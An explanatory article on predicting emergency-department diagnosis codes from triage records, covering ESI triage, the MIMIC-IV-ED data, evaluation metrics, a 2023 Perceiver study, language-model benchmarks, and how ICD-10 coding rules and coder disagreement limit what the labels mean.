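# Predicting diagnosis codes from emergency triage data: safety and reliability before clinical use

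## What does the model predict, and from what?

A machine-learning model, which is a program fitted to past cases, uses the few facts that staff record when a patient arrives at an emergency department to estimate which diagnosis code will be listed first on the patient's record after the visit. Staff record these facts at triage, the brief first assessment that decides how soon a clinician sees the patient. The codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), whose US version, ICD-10-CM, American hospitals use for billing and statistics. Much of the interest in this task comes from the scale of emergency care. US emergency departments had more than 143 million visits in 2018, according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023).

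### From the door to the coded record

Ruth, an invented patient aged 58, walks into the emergency department at 2:10 p.m. A nurse asks why she has come and types "chest pain, dyspnea" (dyspnea is shortness of breath). This short entry is called the chief complaint. The nurse takes Ruth's vital signs: temperature 98.2°F, heart rate 94, 18 breaths a minute, oxygen saturation 97%, blood pressure 152/88. Ruth rates her pain at 6 out of 10. The nurse gives her an acuity level of 2, the second most urgent of five. The triage record is complete by about 2:15, and a code predictor that runs at triage gets no further information.

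The information that settles the diagnosis comes later. Staff record an electrocardiogram, test Ruth's blood for signs of heart muscle damage, and take a chest radiograph. A physician examines her and reviews her history. This takes hours. *EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a median emergency department stay of about 4.6 hours for patients who were then admitted to hospital. Ruth goes home at seven with normal results, a written diagnosis of chest pain, and a note about her high blood pressure. After she leaves, a coder, who turns clinicians' notes into codes, lists R07.9 (chest pain, unspecified) first and I10 (high blood pressure) second.

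Ruth's primary diagnosis is therefore R07.9, a symptom code, which the coding rules accept when the clinician has not confirmed a disease that explains the symptom. Its first three characters, R07, are the label, which is the recorded answer that the model should have produced at a quarter past two. If the blood test had revealed a heart attack, the label would have been I21, but the triage record would have been the same.

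### How a nurse chooses the acuity level

Ruth's level comes from the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which 94% of US emergency departments use, according to the Emergency Nurses Association. The nurse works through four decision points in a fixed order.

At point A, the nurse judges whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as a breathing tube or an emergency drug. If so, the level is 1 and the assessment stops. At point B, a high-risk situation, new confusion, or severe pain or distress leads to level 2. For the remaining patients, the nurse estimates at point C how many kinds of resource the visit will take. Two or more means level 3, one means level 4, and none means level 5. At point D, the nurse checks these less urgent patients' vital signs and reconsiders whether an adult belongs at a more urgent level if their heart rate is above 100, breathing rate is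 above 20, or oxygen saturation is below 92%.

Ruth's triage stops at point B because the handbook lists active chest pain that suggests a blocked heart artery as a level 2 situation. With a twisted ankle, she would probably have been assigned level 4, since a radiograph counts as one resource and a splint and painkillers by mouth count as none. Nurses count types of resource rather than individual items, so a blood count and an electrolyte panel count as one resource, but a blood count and a chest radiograph count as two.

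An acuity level does not identify a diagnosis, since level 2 covers a possible stroke, a suicidal patient and a fever during chemotherapy. The level is also a human estimate, and the handbook cites studies in which nurses assigned the right level 59% of the time. A model that takes the acuity level as an input therefore relies partly on the nurse's judgement, including whatever the nurse noticed but did not type.

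### The structure of a code

The *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), from the US federal health agencies CMS and NCHS, describe how the codes are structured. The first three characters name a category, and further characters divide it, so a complete code has three to seven characters. I10 is a complete code because its category has no subdivisions, but R07 is subdivided and needs further characters, as in R07.9.

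Injury codes can use all seven characters. In S62.001A, S62 means a fracture at the wrist or hand. The next three characters specify an unspecified fracture of the scaphoid, a small wrist bone, on the right side. The final A marks the first phase of treatment for a closed fracture. The 2027 edition contains 74,879 codes, according to Unbound Medicine's *About ICD-10-CM Coding Guide* (2027).

The main reason for predicting only a diagnosis code's category, the part before the decimal point, is that finer detail often isn't known at triage. A triage nurse can't know which wrist bone is broken before the X-ray, for example. *Multi-Modal Perceiver Language Model for Outcome Prediction in Emergency Department* (Boughorbel, Jarray and colleagues, 2023) drops everything after the decimal point, citing the very limited information available at triage. A model also needs a fair number of past examples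 of each answer, and grouping codes into categories gives it more. Li and colleagues found 13,172 distinct diagnosis titles in one hospital's emergency records, which fall into 2,152 categories.

Shortening the codes loses detail. S62 alone merges 210 different diagnoses in that count, so it doesn't show which bone is broken, on which side, or whether the pieces have shifted. R07's full title is "pain in throat and chest", so a prediction of R07 counts as correct both for Ruth and for a patient whose throat hurts. The output also can't be used for billing, because under the guidelines only complete codes are valid for reporting.

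### The public data: MIMIC-IV-ED

Researchers can study records like Ruth's in MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of about 425,000 stays between 2011 and 2019 at one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. In *MIMIC-IV-ED*, Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) describe the current version, which leaves out 22,625 stays kept as a private test set. Users must complete training and sign a data-use agreement for full access, but PhysioNet, which hosts the database, also offers an open sample of 100 patients.

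Two of its six tables matter most here. The triage table has one row per stay, 425,087 in all. Each row contains the chief complaint as free text, six numbers for the vital signs (two of them for blood pressure), the pain score and the acuity level. The table does not include age, so researchers who want it must link to a companion database. Boughorbel and colleagues used only the complaint and the eight numbers, so their model's inputs would not include Ruth's age, 58, or her sex.

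According to MIMIC's official documentation, *The triage table*, 23,415 rows (about 5.5%) lack a temperature, and some temperatures may be in Celsius instead of Fahrenheit. The missing values are probably not random, because the ESI handbook tells nurses to skip vital signs when taking them would delay care for a very sick patient. Acuity levels also depend on local practice. This hospital lists stroke among its triggers for level 1, whereas the national handbook puts signs of a stroke at level 2 unless the patient needs lifesaving treatment at once.

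The diagnosis table holds 899,050 codes, roughly two per stay and at most nine. Trained coders assign them after discharge, for billing. The codes cover only the emergency visit, and a patient who moves to a ward gets a separate set. MIMIC's *The diagnosis table* calls their order a "pseudo-priority" because position 1 usually marks the primary diagnosis but ranking several diagnoses is difficult. Some codes come from the older ninth revision of the ICD, so Boughorbel and colleagues kept only visits with ICD-10 codes. They then limited the list to the 50 most frequent categories and worked with about 120,000 visits.

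### The task as classification

In machine-learning terms this is classification, the choice of one answer from a fixed list. Call the triage record *x* and the list of possible codes *Y*. The model computes a probability *p*(*y* | *x*) for every code *y* in *Y*, and these probabilities add up to 1. Its answer is the code with the highest probability:

*ŷ* = arg max *p*(*y* | *x*), over all *y* in *Y*

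*From Triage to Discharge* (Srirag, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 46 papers on language technology for emergency departments. It uses this same formula for tasks from triage to discharge paperwork, changing only the meanings of *x* and *Y*.

For Ruth the output might be 0.46 for R07, 0.14 for R06 (abnormal breathing), 0.05 for I21 (heart attack), and smaller amounts across the other 47 codes. Training compares these probabilities with the recorded codes of past patients. The usual penalty, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded code. With 0.46 on R07, Ruth's recorded code, the penalty is 0.78, and with 0.05 it would have been 3.0. Training adjusts the model over repeated passes through the data until the average penalty stops falling.

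A model with a fixed list of 50 codes must divide all its probability among them, even for a patient whose condition is not on the list. Test scores do not reflect this failure when researchers have removed such patients from the test data as well.

### Tasks that look similar

Several other models read the same triage record and produce something else, and results for one do not carry over to another.

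Acuity models predict the ESI level. ESI levels have an order, so some mistakes are larger than others. ICD categories have no such order, and R07 is not nearer to S62 than to I21 in any useful sense. Zhang, Guo and Gong (2026), in *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support*, use the ESI order in one of their two acuity scores, which still counts a prediction as correct if it is one level too urgent, but never if it is not urgent enough.

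In the same benchmark, models also give the three most likely diagnoses in words. On one measure, a prediction counts as correct if any of the three matches, which is easier than naming the one recorded code. Free text has no fixed list to check against, so another language model judges whether two descriptions mean the same thing. The inputs also differ. Zhang and colleagues supplied a paragraph on the history of the illness from the discharge note, which is far more detailed than "chest pain, dyspnea". Srirag and colleagues complain that evaluations of triage models often rely on notes written after the fact, and that this inflates accuracy.

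Outcome models predict events. *Benchmarking Emergency Department Triage Prediction Models with Machine Learning* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) used an earlier release of MIMIC-IV-ED to predict admission to hospital, a return within 72 hours, and a "critical outcome", defined as death in hospital or transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. Each label is yes or no and records what happened to the patient without relying on a coder. *From Conventional to Intelligent Triage*, a 2026 systematic review, lists other targets, including a stay of under four hours.

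### How to score the predictions

In this invented example, a researcher tests a model on 100 visits. The model can predict only R07 (chest pain), J18 (pneumonia) or I21 (heart attack). Each row of the table shows the visits with one recorded code, and each column shows the visits with one predicted code.

| Recorded code | Predicted R07 | Predicted J18 | Predicted I21 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
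| R07 chest pain | 63 | 5 | 2 | 70 |
| J18 pneumonia | 5 | 15 | 0 | 20 |
| I21 heart attack | 7 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 75 | 20 | 5 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of correct answers: (63 + 15 + 3) / 100, or 81%.

Precision and recall measure performance on one code at a time. Precision is the share of the model's predictions of a code that were correct, which for heart attack is 3 of 5, or 60%. Recall is the share of patients with that code whom the model identified, which is 3 of 10, or 30%. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 40% here and stays low if either precision or recall is low.

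Researchers use macro or micro averaging to get one figure for all codes. Macro averaging takes the plain mean of the scores for each code, so ten heart attacks count as much as seventy chest pains. Macro recall here is (90 + 75 + 30) / 3, or 65%. Micro averaging pools the counts before computing the score, so common codes have the most influence on the result. Micro recall is 81 of 100, or 81%, which doesn't show that the model missed seven of the ten heart attacks.

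When a model gives exactly one code per patient, every wrong answer is a false alarm for one code and a miss for another, so micro precision, micro recall and accuracy must be equal. Boughorbel and colleagues report 74%, 50% and 43% respectively, so they scored in some other way. Their paper gives no formula, but the numbers fit correct answers divided by the sum of correct answers, false alarms and misses, which counts each wrong answer twice. On that formula, the model in the table would score 81 / 119, or 68%, instead of 81%. The 43% is therefore probably lower than the share of patients whose top-ranked code was right.

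AUC measures how well the model ranks patients by their probability of a diagnosis, regardless of which diagnosis it finally picks. For heart attack, it is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who had one a higher heart-attack probability than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The table yields 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs, and if the model ordered 810 of them correctly, its AUC would be 0.90. High AUCs are easy to misread because the model could still have the 30% recall above. It can give a patient a higher heart-attack probability than almost everyone else and still give that patient an even higher probability of chest pain.

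### Proposed uses

Boughorbel and colleagues propose using their predictions to plan staffing and manage demand. This is the least demanding use of the model because it requires only totals, not individual answers. If twenty people in the waiting room each have a 15% probability of a fracture code, the radiography team can expect three fractures without knowing which patients have them, provided the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies.

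Other uses concern individual patients. A predicted category could direct the patient to the right area or specialist. Zhang and colleagues test referral as a separate task, but their data contained no referral labels, so they used a language model to derive them from each patient's primary diagnosis. A prediction could also prompt early tests. *Creating an automated trigger for sepsis clinical decision support* (2017) describes a model that predicts from triage text and vital signs which patients' visits will end with an infection code. The prediction is used to start decision support for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software could also show the physician a short list of likely diagnoses.

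Srirag and colleagues found no report of clinical deployment in an emergency department in the 46 papers they reviewed. The nearest case was a diagnosis system on an online consultation platform.

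## How accurate have these models been?

Researchers test accuracy on stored records by giving a model the triage entries from past visits and comparing its predictions with the codes that coders later assigned. A model given only the nurse's notes and measurements has predicted the right category for about half of patients, when the only options were the 50 most common categories. Models with higher scores were given more information about the illness, allowed several guesses, or both.

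### Chief complaints and outbreak detection

Health departments monitor emergency records for outbreaks, and the chief complaint is useful for this because it is available soon after arrival, long before the final diagnosis code. *Chief complaint classification with recurrent neural networks* (Lee, Levin and colleagues, 2019) tested how much the complaint reveals about the diagnosis. The team, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Sandia National Laboratories, started with 3.6 million visits that New York City's health department had collected in 2016. They could use 2.1 million, since the rest lacked a diagnosis code or any text. They also dropped visits whose codes fell into more than one diagnosis group, which would have excluded Ruth, who left with codes for both chest pain and high blood pressure.

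The labels were about 280 groups of related ICD codes. The best model was a recurrent neural network, which processes the complaint word by word and keeps a running summary. Its F1, weighted by group size, was 47.4%. Naive Bayes, a word-counting method already used for surveillance, reached 40.5% at best. When the same network was given the written discharge diagnosis instead of the complaint, its F1 rose above 99%. That task was easy because much of the discharge text came straight from the code dictionary, but the gap suggests that the complaint limited the result more than the choice of network did.

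F1 scores varied widely by condition. They were 84% for burns, 81% for epilepsy and convulsions, and 79% for alcohol-related disorders, which a triage nurse can often recognise. They were 26% for viral infection and 15% for influenza. Both can cause fever and cough, as can many other illnesses.

Surveillance needs correct totals more than correct individual predictions, and Lee and colleagues note that a weak classifier can still produce accurate totals. The network did this for alcohol-related disorders, predicting 39.9 cases per 1,000 visits against 37.5 recorded. But it predicted 0.3 influenza cases per 1,000 visits when coders had recorded 2.0, and almost twice as many cases of abdominal pain as coders recorded. Staffing forecasts based on predicted codes could be wrong in the same way.

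### The 2023 experiment

Boughorbel and colleagues trained a model to pick one of the 50 most frequent diagnosis categories for each of about 120,000 visits. Its inputs were the patient's complaint, converted to lowercase with punctuation removed, and eight numbers recorded by the triage nurse.

Their network was a Perceiver, a design that Jaegle, Gimeno and colleagues (2021) introduced for large inputs such as images.

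1. The network turns each word of "chest pain dyspnea" into a list of 16 numbers, called an embedding. Training sets the values. Her eight measurements go in unchanged: 98.2, 94, 18, 97, 152, 88, 6 and 2.
2. Words and measurements sit side by side in one input array. Separately, the network holds a small latent array, a kind of scratchpad of size 16, whose starting contents are the same for every patient and also come from training.
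3. In the cross-attention step, each row of the scratchpad produces a query *q*, and each input item *j* produces a key *k*ⱼ and a value *v*ⱼ. The weight on item *j* is exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ/√*d*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all items, where *d* is the length of the vectors. The row then takes in the weighted average of the values, so items whose keys match the query contribute most.
4. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, lets the rows of the scratchpad exchange information. Here the network can combine "chest pain" with a blood pressure of 152.
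5. The network carries out steps 3 and 4 four times, returning to the original input on each round, and finally converts the scratchpad into scores for the 50 codes.

This design is attractive for triage data because words and numbers can enter the same network and mix at several depths. With images, it also saves a great deal of computing, because the network compares each pixel with a short scratchpad instead of every other pixel. That saving hardly matters for a triage record, which has perhaps a dozen items.

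Transformers normally attach a position marker to each item because word order affects meaning, but the order of columns in a table is arbitrary. The only adaptation was to remove these markers from the eight numbers, which raised the reported accuracy from 39% to 43%.

Training ran for 50 passes through the data. The researchers repeated the whole procedure five times, each with a new random split into training and test visits, and averaged the test results. They also trained versions on the text alone and on the eight numbers alone. Their table labels the numbers "vitals", although they include pain and acuity.

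| Input | Average | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and numbers | micro | 74 | 50 | 60 | 43 | 96 |
| Text only | micro | 76 | 43 | 55 | 37 | 95 |
| Numbers only | micro | 46 | 27 | 32 | 21 | 71 |
| Text and numbers | macro | 66 | 38 | 48 | 32 | 94 |
| Text only | macro | 60 | 29 | 39 | 25 | 92 |
| Numbers only | macro | 39 | 16 | 21 | 12 | 80 |

Most of the model's accuracy came from the complaint. Adding the numerical data raised micro recall by seven percentage points but lowered micro precision from 76% to 74%, contrary to the paper's statement that the combination was better on every measure. Macro recall, which counts every code equally, was only 38% with both inputs, so the model did noticeably worse on the less common of the 50 codes.

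The numerical data improved predictions for some codes much more than for others. The largest gains in AUC were 5.6 points for sepsis (A41), 5.4 for disorders of fluid and acid-base balance (E87), 4.0 for disturbed skin sensation such as numbness (R20), 3.9 for atrial fibrillation (I48, an irregular heart rhythm) and 3.1 for stroke caused by a blocked artery (I63). AUC did not improve for five codes: other anaemias (D64), asthma (J45), adverse effects such as allergic reactions (T78), emotional symptoms (R45) and fracture of the thigh bone (S72).

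Most of this is plausible. Sepsis disturbs temperature, pulse and breathing, and a broken thigh bone has no typical temperature. The researchers had expected oxygen saturation to help with asthma, and suggested that it did not because patients' signs on arrival vary too much. A simpler explanation may be that the complaint often already points to asthma. Lee and colleagues' network reached an F1 of 68% for asthma without any measurements.

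### Working through the 43%

The 43% appeared earlier as a probable case of correct answers divided by correct answers, false alarms and misses together. The full set of results allows a closer check. In terms of precision *P* and recall *R*, that quantity is

1 / (1/*P* + 1/*R* − 1)

The score calculated from a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.50 is 42.5%, compared with a published 43%. The calculated score is 37.9% for text alone, compared with a published 37%, and 20.5% for the numbers alone, compared with 21%. The calculated and published scores also agree to within one percentage point for the macro-averaged results, and to within two for the version with position markers.

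Precision and recall would be equal if the model named exactly one code for every visit, so the gap between them still needs an explanation. Suppose it instead gave each of 100 visits at most one code. A recall of 50% means 50 of those codes were correct. If those 50 were 74% of all the codes given, the model gave about 68 codes, 18 of them wrong, and left 32 visits without a code.

A common scoring rule, which counts a code only when its probability exceeds 0.5, would produce this pattern. The probabilities add up to 1, so no visit can receive two codes, and many will receive none. Ruth's invented prediction, with 0.46 on R07, would count as a miss even though the correct code ranked first.

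This is all inferred from the published figures, because Boughorbel and colleagues do not describe their scoring rule. If the inference is right, the model ranked the correct code first in between 50% and 82% of visits, depending on the 32 unanswered visits. The true figure is probably in the lower part of that range, because a well-calibrated model is right less than half the time when its best guess has a probability below 0.5. That would put the total under 66%.

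By the same arithmetic, the model would have answered for about 57 visits in 100 with text alone and been right for 43. Adding the eight numbers let it answer for about 11 more, and it got 7 of those right.

### Why an AUC of 96 can mislead

An AUC of 96% describes how well a model ranks patients, and it can seem close to perfect when quoted without the 50% recall. A clinician who sees a warning also needs to know how likely the patient is to have the condition. This is the positive predictive value, the medical name for precision, and it depends heavily on how common the condition is.

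A model with an AUC of 0.96 could reasonably detect 80% of patients with a given code (its sensitivity, or recall) and correctly rule out the code in 95% of those without it (its specificity). If the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, this AUC gives almost exactly 80% sensitivity at 95% specificity.

In 10,000 visits with 50 possible codes, the average code accounts for 2% of visits, or 200 patients. The model correctly flags 160 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,800, or 490 people. Of the 650 patients flagged, 160 have the condition, so the positive predictive value is about 25%.

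If a condition is present in 0.1% of visits, 10,000 visits will include 10 patients who have it. The model flags 8 of them along with about 500 patients who don't have the condition, so its positive predictive value drops to about 1.6%, although its AUC has not changed. Staff would have to consider more than 60 false positives for every patient correctly flagged.

A lower AUC means more missed patients at the same rate of false alarms. *Enhancing clinical decision support with physiological waveforms* (Lopez Alcaraz, Bouma and Strodthoff, 2024) reports models that predict 1,428 diagnosis codes from the first 90 minutes of a visit. The inputs include laboratory values and electrocardiograms but not the chief complaint. The best model had an average AUC of 0.826, and 609 codes scored above 0.8. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a model with an AUC of 0.8 finds only about a third of the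 patients with a condition if it wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The lower average does not mean this model is worse than the Perceiver, because this model was tested on far more codes, many of them rarer.

### The acuity level as an input

Boughorbel and colleagues' model takes the acuity level as an input, so it can't run until the nurse has decided how urgent the patient is. It could inform only later decisions, such as the choice of treatment area or first tests.

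The acuity level may also explain part of the accuracy. When the researchers inspected the cross-attention weights, pain and acuity stood out among the eight numbers. Attention weights are an imperfect guide to what drives a prediction, but the pattern of gains also suggests that acuity matters. Temperature and pulse reveal little about numbness, yet the code for disturbed skin sensation gained four points. A nurse who hears about sudden numbness will think of stroke and choose a more urgent level, so the model could be picking up the nurse's suspicion through the acuity level. Training a version without acuity would settle the question, but the paper reports no such test. Lopez Alcaraz and colleagues also give their model the acuity score, so the same question applies to their results.

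A hospital that wanted a prediction early enough to help the nurse choose the triage level would have to retrain the model without that level as an input and measure its accuracy again. The published figures of 74% and 50% would no longer apply.

### What the 2023 paper leaves unreported

The paper gives no calibration results, so readers can't tell whether the probabilities are accurate enough for the workforce planning the researchers propose.

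All the data came from one hospital, so the results don't show how the model would perform where nurses use different abbreviations or coders assign codes differently. Scores were very similar across the five random splits, with standard deviations below half a point for the full model, but that variation reflects only how the one hospital's visits were divided.

The paper also doesn't state whether the splits kept each patient's visits together. Johnson and colleagues explain that patients in MIMIC-IV-ED can have several stays under one identifier. If the researchers split the data by visit, a patient who returned with the same complaint and received the same code could appear in both the training and test data, and the model would get credit for repeating a code it had already seen for that patient. The effect may be small because the model uses so few inputs, but the published results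 offer no way to check.

Finally, the study compared the Perceiver only with variants of itself. Without results from a simple word-counting model or a clinician's guess on the same visits, it is hard to judge how much of the 50% recall required a neural network. The scores also exclude every patient whose diagnosis fell outside the 50 categories.

### Language models and longer histories

Research has since moved towards general-purpose language models, a trend that Srirag and colleagues found across emergency department tasks. *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support* (Gaber, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) tested versions of Anthropic's Claude on 2,000 cases drawn from MIMIC. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues reused most of that design on 2,083 cases to see whether small open models, which a hospital could run on its own computers, would do as well. *ER-Reason*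 (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used 3,984 visits to a large academic medical centre and asked models for the precise diagnosis code. The scores from these studies differ widely, mostly because the tests were not the same.

| Study | What the model reads | What counts as correct | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boughorbel and colleagues | Complaint, vital signs, pain, acuity | The recorded category, out of 50 | 50% recall |
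| Gaber and colleagues | History of the illness, patient details, vital signs | Any of three diagnoses matches a recorded one | 82% |
| Zhang and colleagues | History of the illness, patient details, vital signs | Any of three diagnoses matches a recorded one | 74% for small models, 84% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Mehandru and colleagues | Clinical notes | The exact ICD-10 code | 40% |

The 82% and 84% come from tests that used a history of 50 to 2,000 characters from the discharge note, so they don't show that anyone can name the diagnosis at triage. Ruth's history might record when the pain began, whether it spread to her arm, what she was doing at the time and which heart conditions run in her family. A clinician has to ask those questions first, and nobody had done so at 2:15 p.m. Gaber and colleagues tried to limit the problem by discarding the rest of the note, but they acknowledge that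 the source may still introduce bias. They write that researchers would ideally use recordings of the patient's first contact with staff, which do not exist for these cases.

When the models had the patient's history, vital signs added almost nothing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named at least one correct diagnosis in 82.0% of cases without them and 82.1% with them. Adding them raised the score by 0.85 points for a version that could also search 30 million research abstracts and lowered it by 0.3 points for the smallest model. The gain in the 2023 experiment was seven points of recall. One likely reason for the difference is that a good history already contains much of what the measurements would show. Another is that Claude received the vital signs but not the nurse's acuity level.

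The scoring was also generous. Models had three attempts, a prediction could match any of several primary diagnoses, and the language model acting as judge accepted a broader category as correct. Gaber and colleagues checked the judge against four clinicians on 400 cases, with two clinicians for each case. The judge agreed with an individual clinician 83% of the time on average, with at least one of the two in 96% of judgements, and with both in 71%. With that much disagreement, differences of one or two percentage points between models are not meaningful.

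Zhang and colleagues had only about 1,250 cases for training and 417 for testing. Training raised the accuracy of their best small model for diagnosis, Mistral-7B, from 64% to 74%, whether they adjusted all its parameters or froze them and trained only a set of vectors added in front of the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 84% with no task-specific training. With 417 test cases, chance can move a score by about four points either way, so the ten-point gap between the two models is probably real. The small models clearly trailed Claude only on diagnosis. On the other two tasks, predicting exact acuity level and specialist referral, some of them beat it.

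These cases also differ from the patients in an ordinary waiting room. Only 12 of the 2,083 were at acuity level 4 and none were at level 5, so sprains and minor cuts are nearly absent. The researchers excluded patients who had died.

In the test with the strictest scoring, Mehandru and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 Thinking, the best of eight models, gave the exact ICD-10 code in 39.9% of visits, although OpenAI's earlier o1 model had exceeded physician baselines on published teaching cases. Some of the errors must come from the size of the code list and from local coding habits, which the models could not learn because they received no training examples. But scoring by 530 broad groups raised the result only to 45.1%, so most of the wrong codes were in the wrong group altogether.

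All of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier. Stronger models have been released since, so current systems may well score higher on the same notes.

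## What does a diagnosis code record?

A prediction counts as correct when it matches the code on the patient's record, so a model's score is only as informative as the codes it is checked against. Coders work from the clinician's notes, so the code records what the clinician was willing to document as established by the end of the visit. This can differ from what the patient had, sometimes because of the coding rules.

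### How a suspected disease becomes a symptom

US coders follow guidelines that CMS and NCHS revise every year. The fiscal year 2027 edition took effect on October 1, 2026. Section IV covers outpatient visits, including emergency visits that end with the patient going home. Under part G, the coder lists first the condition or other reason chiefly responsible for the services provided. Part D allowed Ruth's coder to list a symptom first. Under part H, the coder may not code a disease that the clinician calls "probable", "suspected", "rule out" or a "working diagnosis", and must instead record whatever is certain, such as a symptom or an abnormal test result.

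Martin, another invented patient, is 61 and arrives with chest pain. His electrocardiogram looks normal and his first blood test is borderline. The physician takes a second blood sample, writes "suspected heart attack, repeat test pending", and sends him home before the laboratory reports. The coder is not allowed to use I21 (heart attack) for a suspected case, so lists R07.9, the same code as Ruth's. The next morning the second result comes back high and the hospital calls Martin back. His second visit gets an I21 code, but the first keeps R07.9 unless somebody amends the note.

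If Martin's first visit is in the test data, a prediction of R07 from his triage record counts as correct and a prediction of I21 counts as wrong, even though a heart attack caused his pain and a warning might have kept him in the department.

The rules differ for hospital inpatients, whose principal diagnosis is the condition established "after study" as the main reason for the admission. If the clinician still calls a disease "probable" or "suspected" at discharge, the coder records it as if it were confirmed. If the hospital had admitted Martin and his final note had still read "suspected heart attack", his label would have been I21. Emergency codes therefore tend to leave out diseases that patients had, while inpatient codes include some unconfirmed diagnoses that may be wrong.

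### Which code comes first

Part G ranks conditions by the services they required, not by how dangerous they are. The order of codes in MIMIC-IV-ED is only a "pseudo-priority", so the first code there is an even less reliable guide to which condition was most dangerous.

One stay in the open sample, PhysioNet's *MIMIC-IV-ED Demo*, has two dangerous diagnoses. The coder listed an aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery) first and a heart attack second. If a model is trained only on the first code, this patient is labeled as not having a heart attack, and a prediction of I21, the code for a heart attack, would count as an error.

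Other databases define the first-listed diagnosis differently. *A Comparison of Emergency Department Visit Data* (Schappert, Alford and colleagues, 2026) compares two national surveys. In the older one, which ended in 2022, field staff listed first the diagnosis closest to the patient's main reason for coming. The newer survey uses whichever diagnosis the hospital or data supplier marked as primary, and about 20% of its visits have none marked. A model trained on one such source and used on another could lose accuracy even if the patients were identical.

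### Symptom codes as labels

Symptom codes are the most common kind of primary diagnosis in US emergency care. CDC's *National Hospital Ambulatory Medical Care Survey* estimates that 25.5% of the 155.4 million visits in 2022 had a primary diagnosis from the chapter for symptoms, signs and abnormal findings (R00–R99). Injuries came next, at 15.9%. Chest pain was the main reason for about 8.4 million visits, but only about 378,000 of all visits (0.2%) had a primary diagnosis of heart attack.

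*Do Emergency Department Patients Receive a Pathological Diagnosis?* (Wen, Espinola and colleagues, 2015) covers adults sent home from US emergency departments between 1993 and 2009. Of those who came with chest pain, 55% received at least one code for a disease, and the rest received only symptom codes. The share with a disease code was 71% for abdominal pain and 70% for headache. For chest pain, it fell from 63% in 1993 to 52% in 2009, although diagnostic tests had improved.

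Accuracy is easy to misread when the diagnosis code records a symptom. A program that converted the words "chest pain" into the symptom code R07 would match the label for many patients with chest pain, but staff would learn only what the patient had already told them. Researchers can check for this by reporting accuracy separately for visits with symptom labels and visits with disease labels, and by comparing the model with a lookup table from complaints to symptom codes.

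A symptom code doesn't mean the problem was minor, either. R07.9 could describe a patient whose tests ruled out heart disease, one like Martin whose tests were pending, or one who had no tests. The chapter also contains serious findings, and one stay in the PhysioNet sample has R78.81, bacteria in the blood, as its first code.

Wen and colleagues suggest that emergency physicians may record a symptom instead of a diagnosis because of personal style, fear of malpractice claims, beliefs about billing, or the view that their job is to exclude life-threatening disease, not to find the exact cause. Wharton, Bailey and colleagues note that emergency staff put triage and patient care first, which can leave notes without enough detail for a specific code. They link this to the heavy use of "unspecified head injury". A model trained on these codes learns these recording habits as well as the medical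 patterns.

### How far do coders agree?

Two trained people can read the same chart and choose different codes. In *Coding reliability and agreement of international classification of disease, 10th revision (ICD-10)*, Peng, Eastwood and colleagues had auditors recode 1,636 visits to 11 emergency departments in Alberta, Canada. The auditors and the hospital's coder chose the same category for the main diagnosis in 86.5% of visits.

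Agreement at individual hospitals ranged from 68.4% to 95.2%. Differences between auditors may explain part of that range. One experienced coordinator audited every Calgary record, and agreement there was 93.9%, while students did the first audit elsewhere.

In 16.5% of the disagreements, or about 3% of all visits, one coder recorded a symptom and the other a related disease. These cases matter most for safety, because the choice of code determines whether a patient counts as having a disease. Agreement also varied by diagnosis. The auditors confirmed all 61 of the hospital coders' R07 codes, but only 15 of their 20 codes for pneumonia (J18).

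CDC found similar results in its own quality checks. In *Machine Learning for Medical Coding in Healthcare Surveys*, Lucas, Hadley and colleagues (2021) compared pairs of coders who had worked independently on the same emergency visits. They measured agreement with the Jaccard coefficient, the number of codes that both coders chose divided by the number that at least one chose. If one coder gives Ruth R07 and I10 (high blood pressure) and another gives her R07 and R03 (a raised reading without a diagnosis), they share one code out of three and score 0.33.

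For three-character diagnosis codes, average agreement was 0.88 between two human coders and 0.78 between a model and the final human codes. The model read the same short diagnosis text as the coders, plus age and sex, and only had to translate it into codes, not predict them from triage data. The coders did not see the full chart, so the 0.88 doesn't reflect any disagreement about which parts of a chart should be coded.

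Physicians did no better in *Mapping Free-Text Emergency Department Diagnoses to ICD-10 Codes* (Hartka, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), where three of them coded 90 discharge diagnoses typed in Scottish emergency departments. Each physician matched the agreed reference in 88–90% of cases on the first three characters, but in only 76–79% on the full code. The reference came partly from the physicians' own answers, so these figures may overstate their accuracy. The lower match on full codes is another reason to predict only the three-character category.

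Coder disagreement limits the accuracy that any model can reach. If each visit has one best code, each coder finds it with probability *a*, and two coders rarely make the same mistake, then they agree in about *a*² of visits. Agreement of 86.5% gives *a* = 0.93, so a model that always gave the best code would match the recorded one about 93% of the time. At the Alberta hospital with the lowest agreement, the same calculation gives 83%. Coder disagreement therefore explains only a small part of the 2023 model's errors, since the model found the recorded category for about half of its patients.

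### Diseases that nobody tested for

Agreement between coders shows only that they read the chart the same way. If nobody tested the patient for a disease, the chart won't contain it and every coder will leave it out. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which a human decision (here, whether to test) determines which answers get into the data.

For a patient with triage record *x*, the chance that a disease appears in the codes is

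*P*(recorded | *x*) = *P*(disease | *x*) × *P*(found | disease, *x*)

This assumes that staff never record the disease in a patient who doesn't have it. The model learns the product on the left, but a clinician wants the first term on the right.

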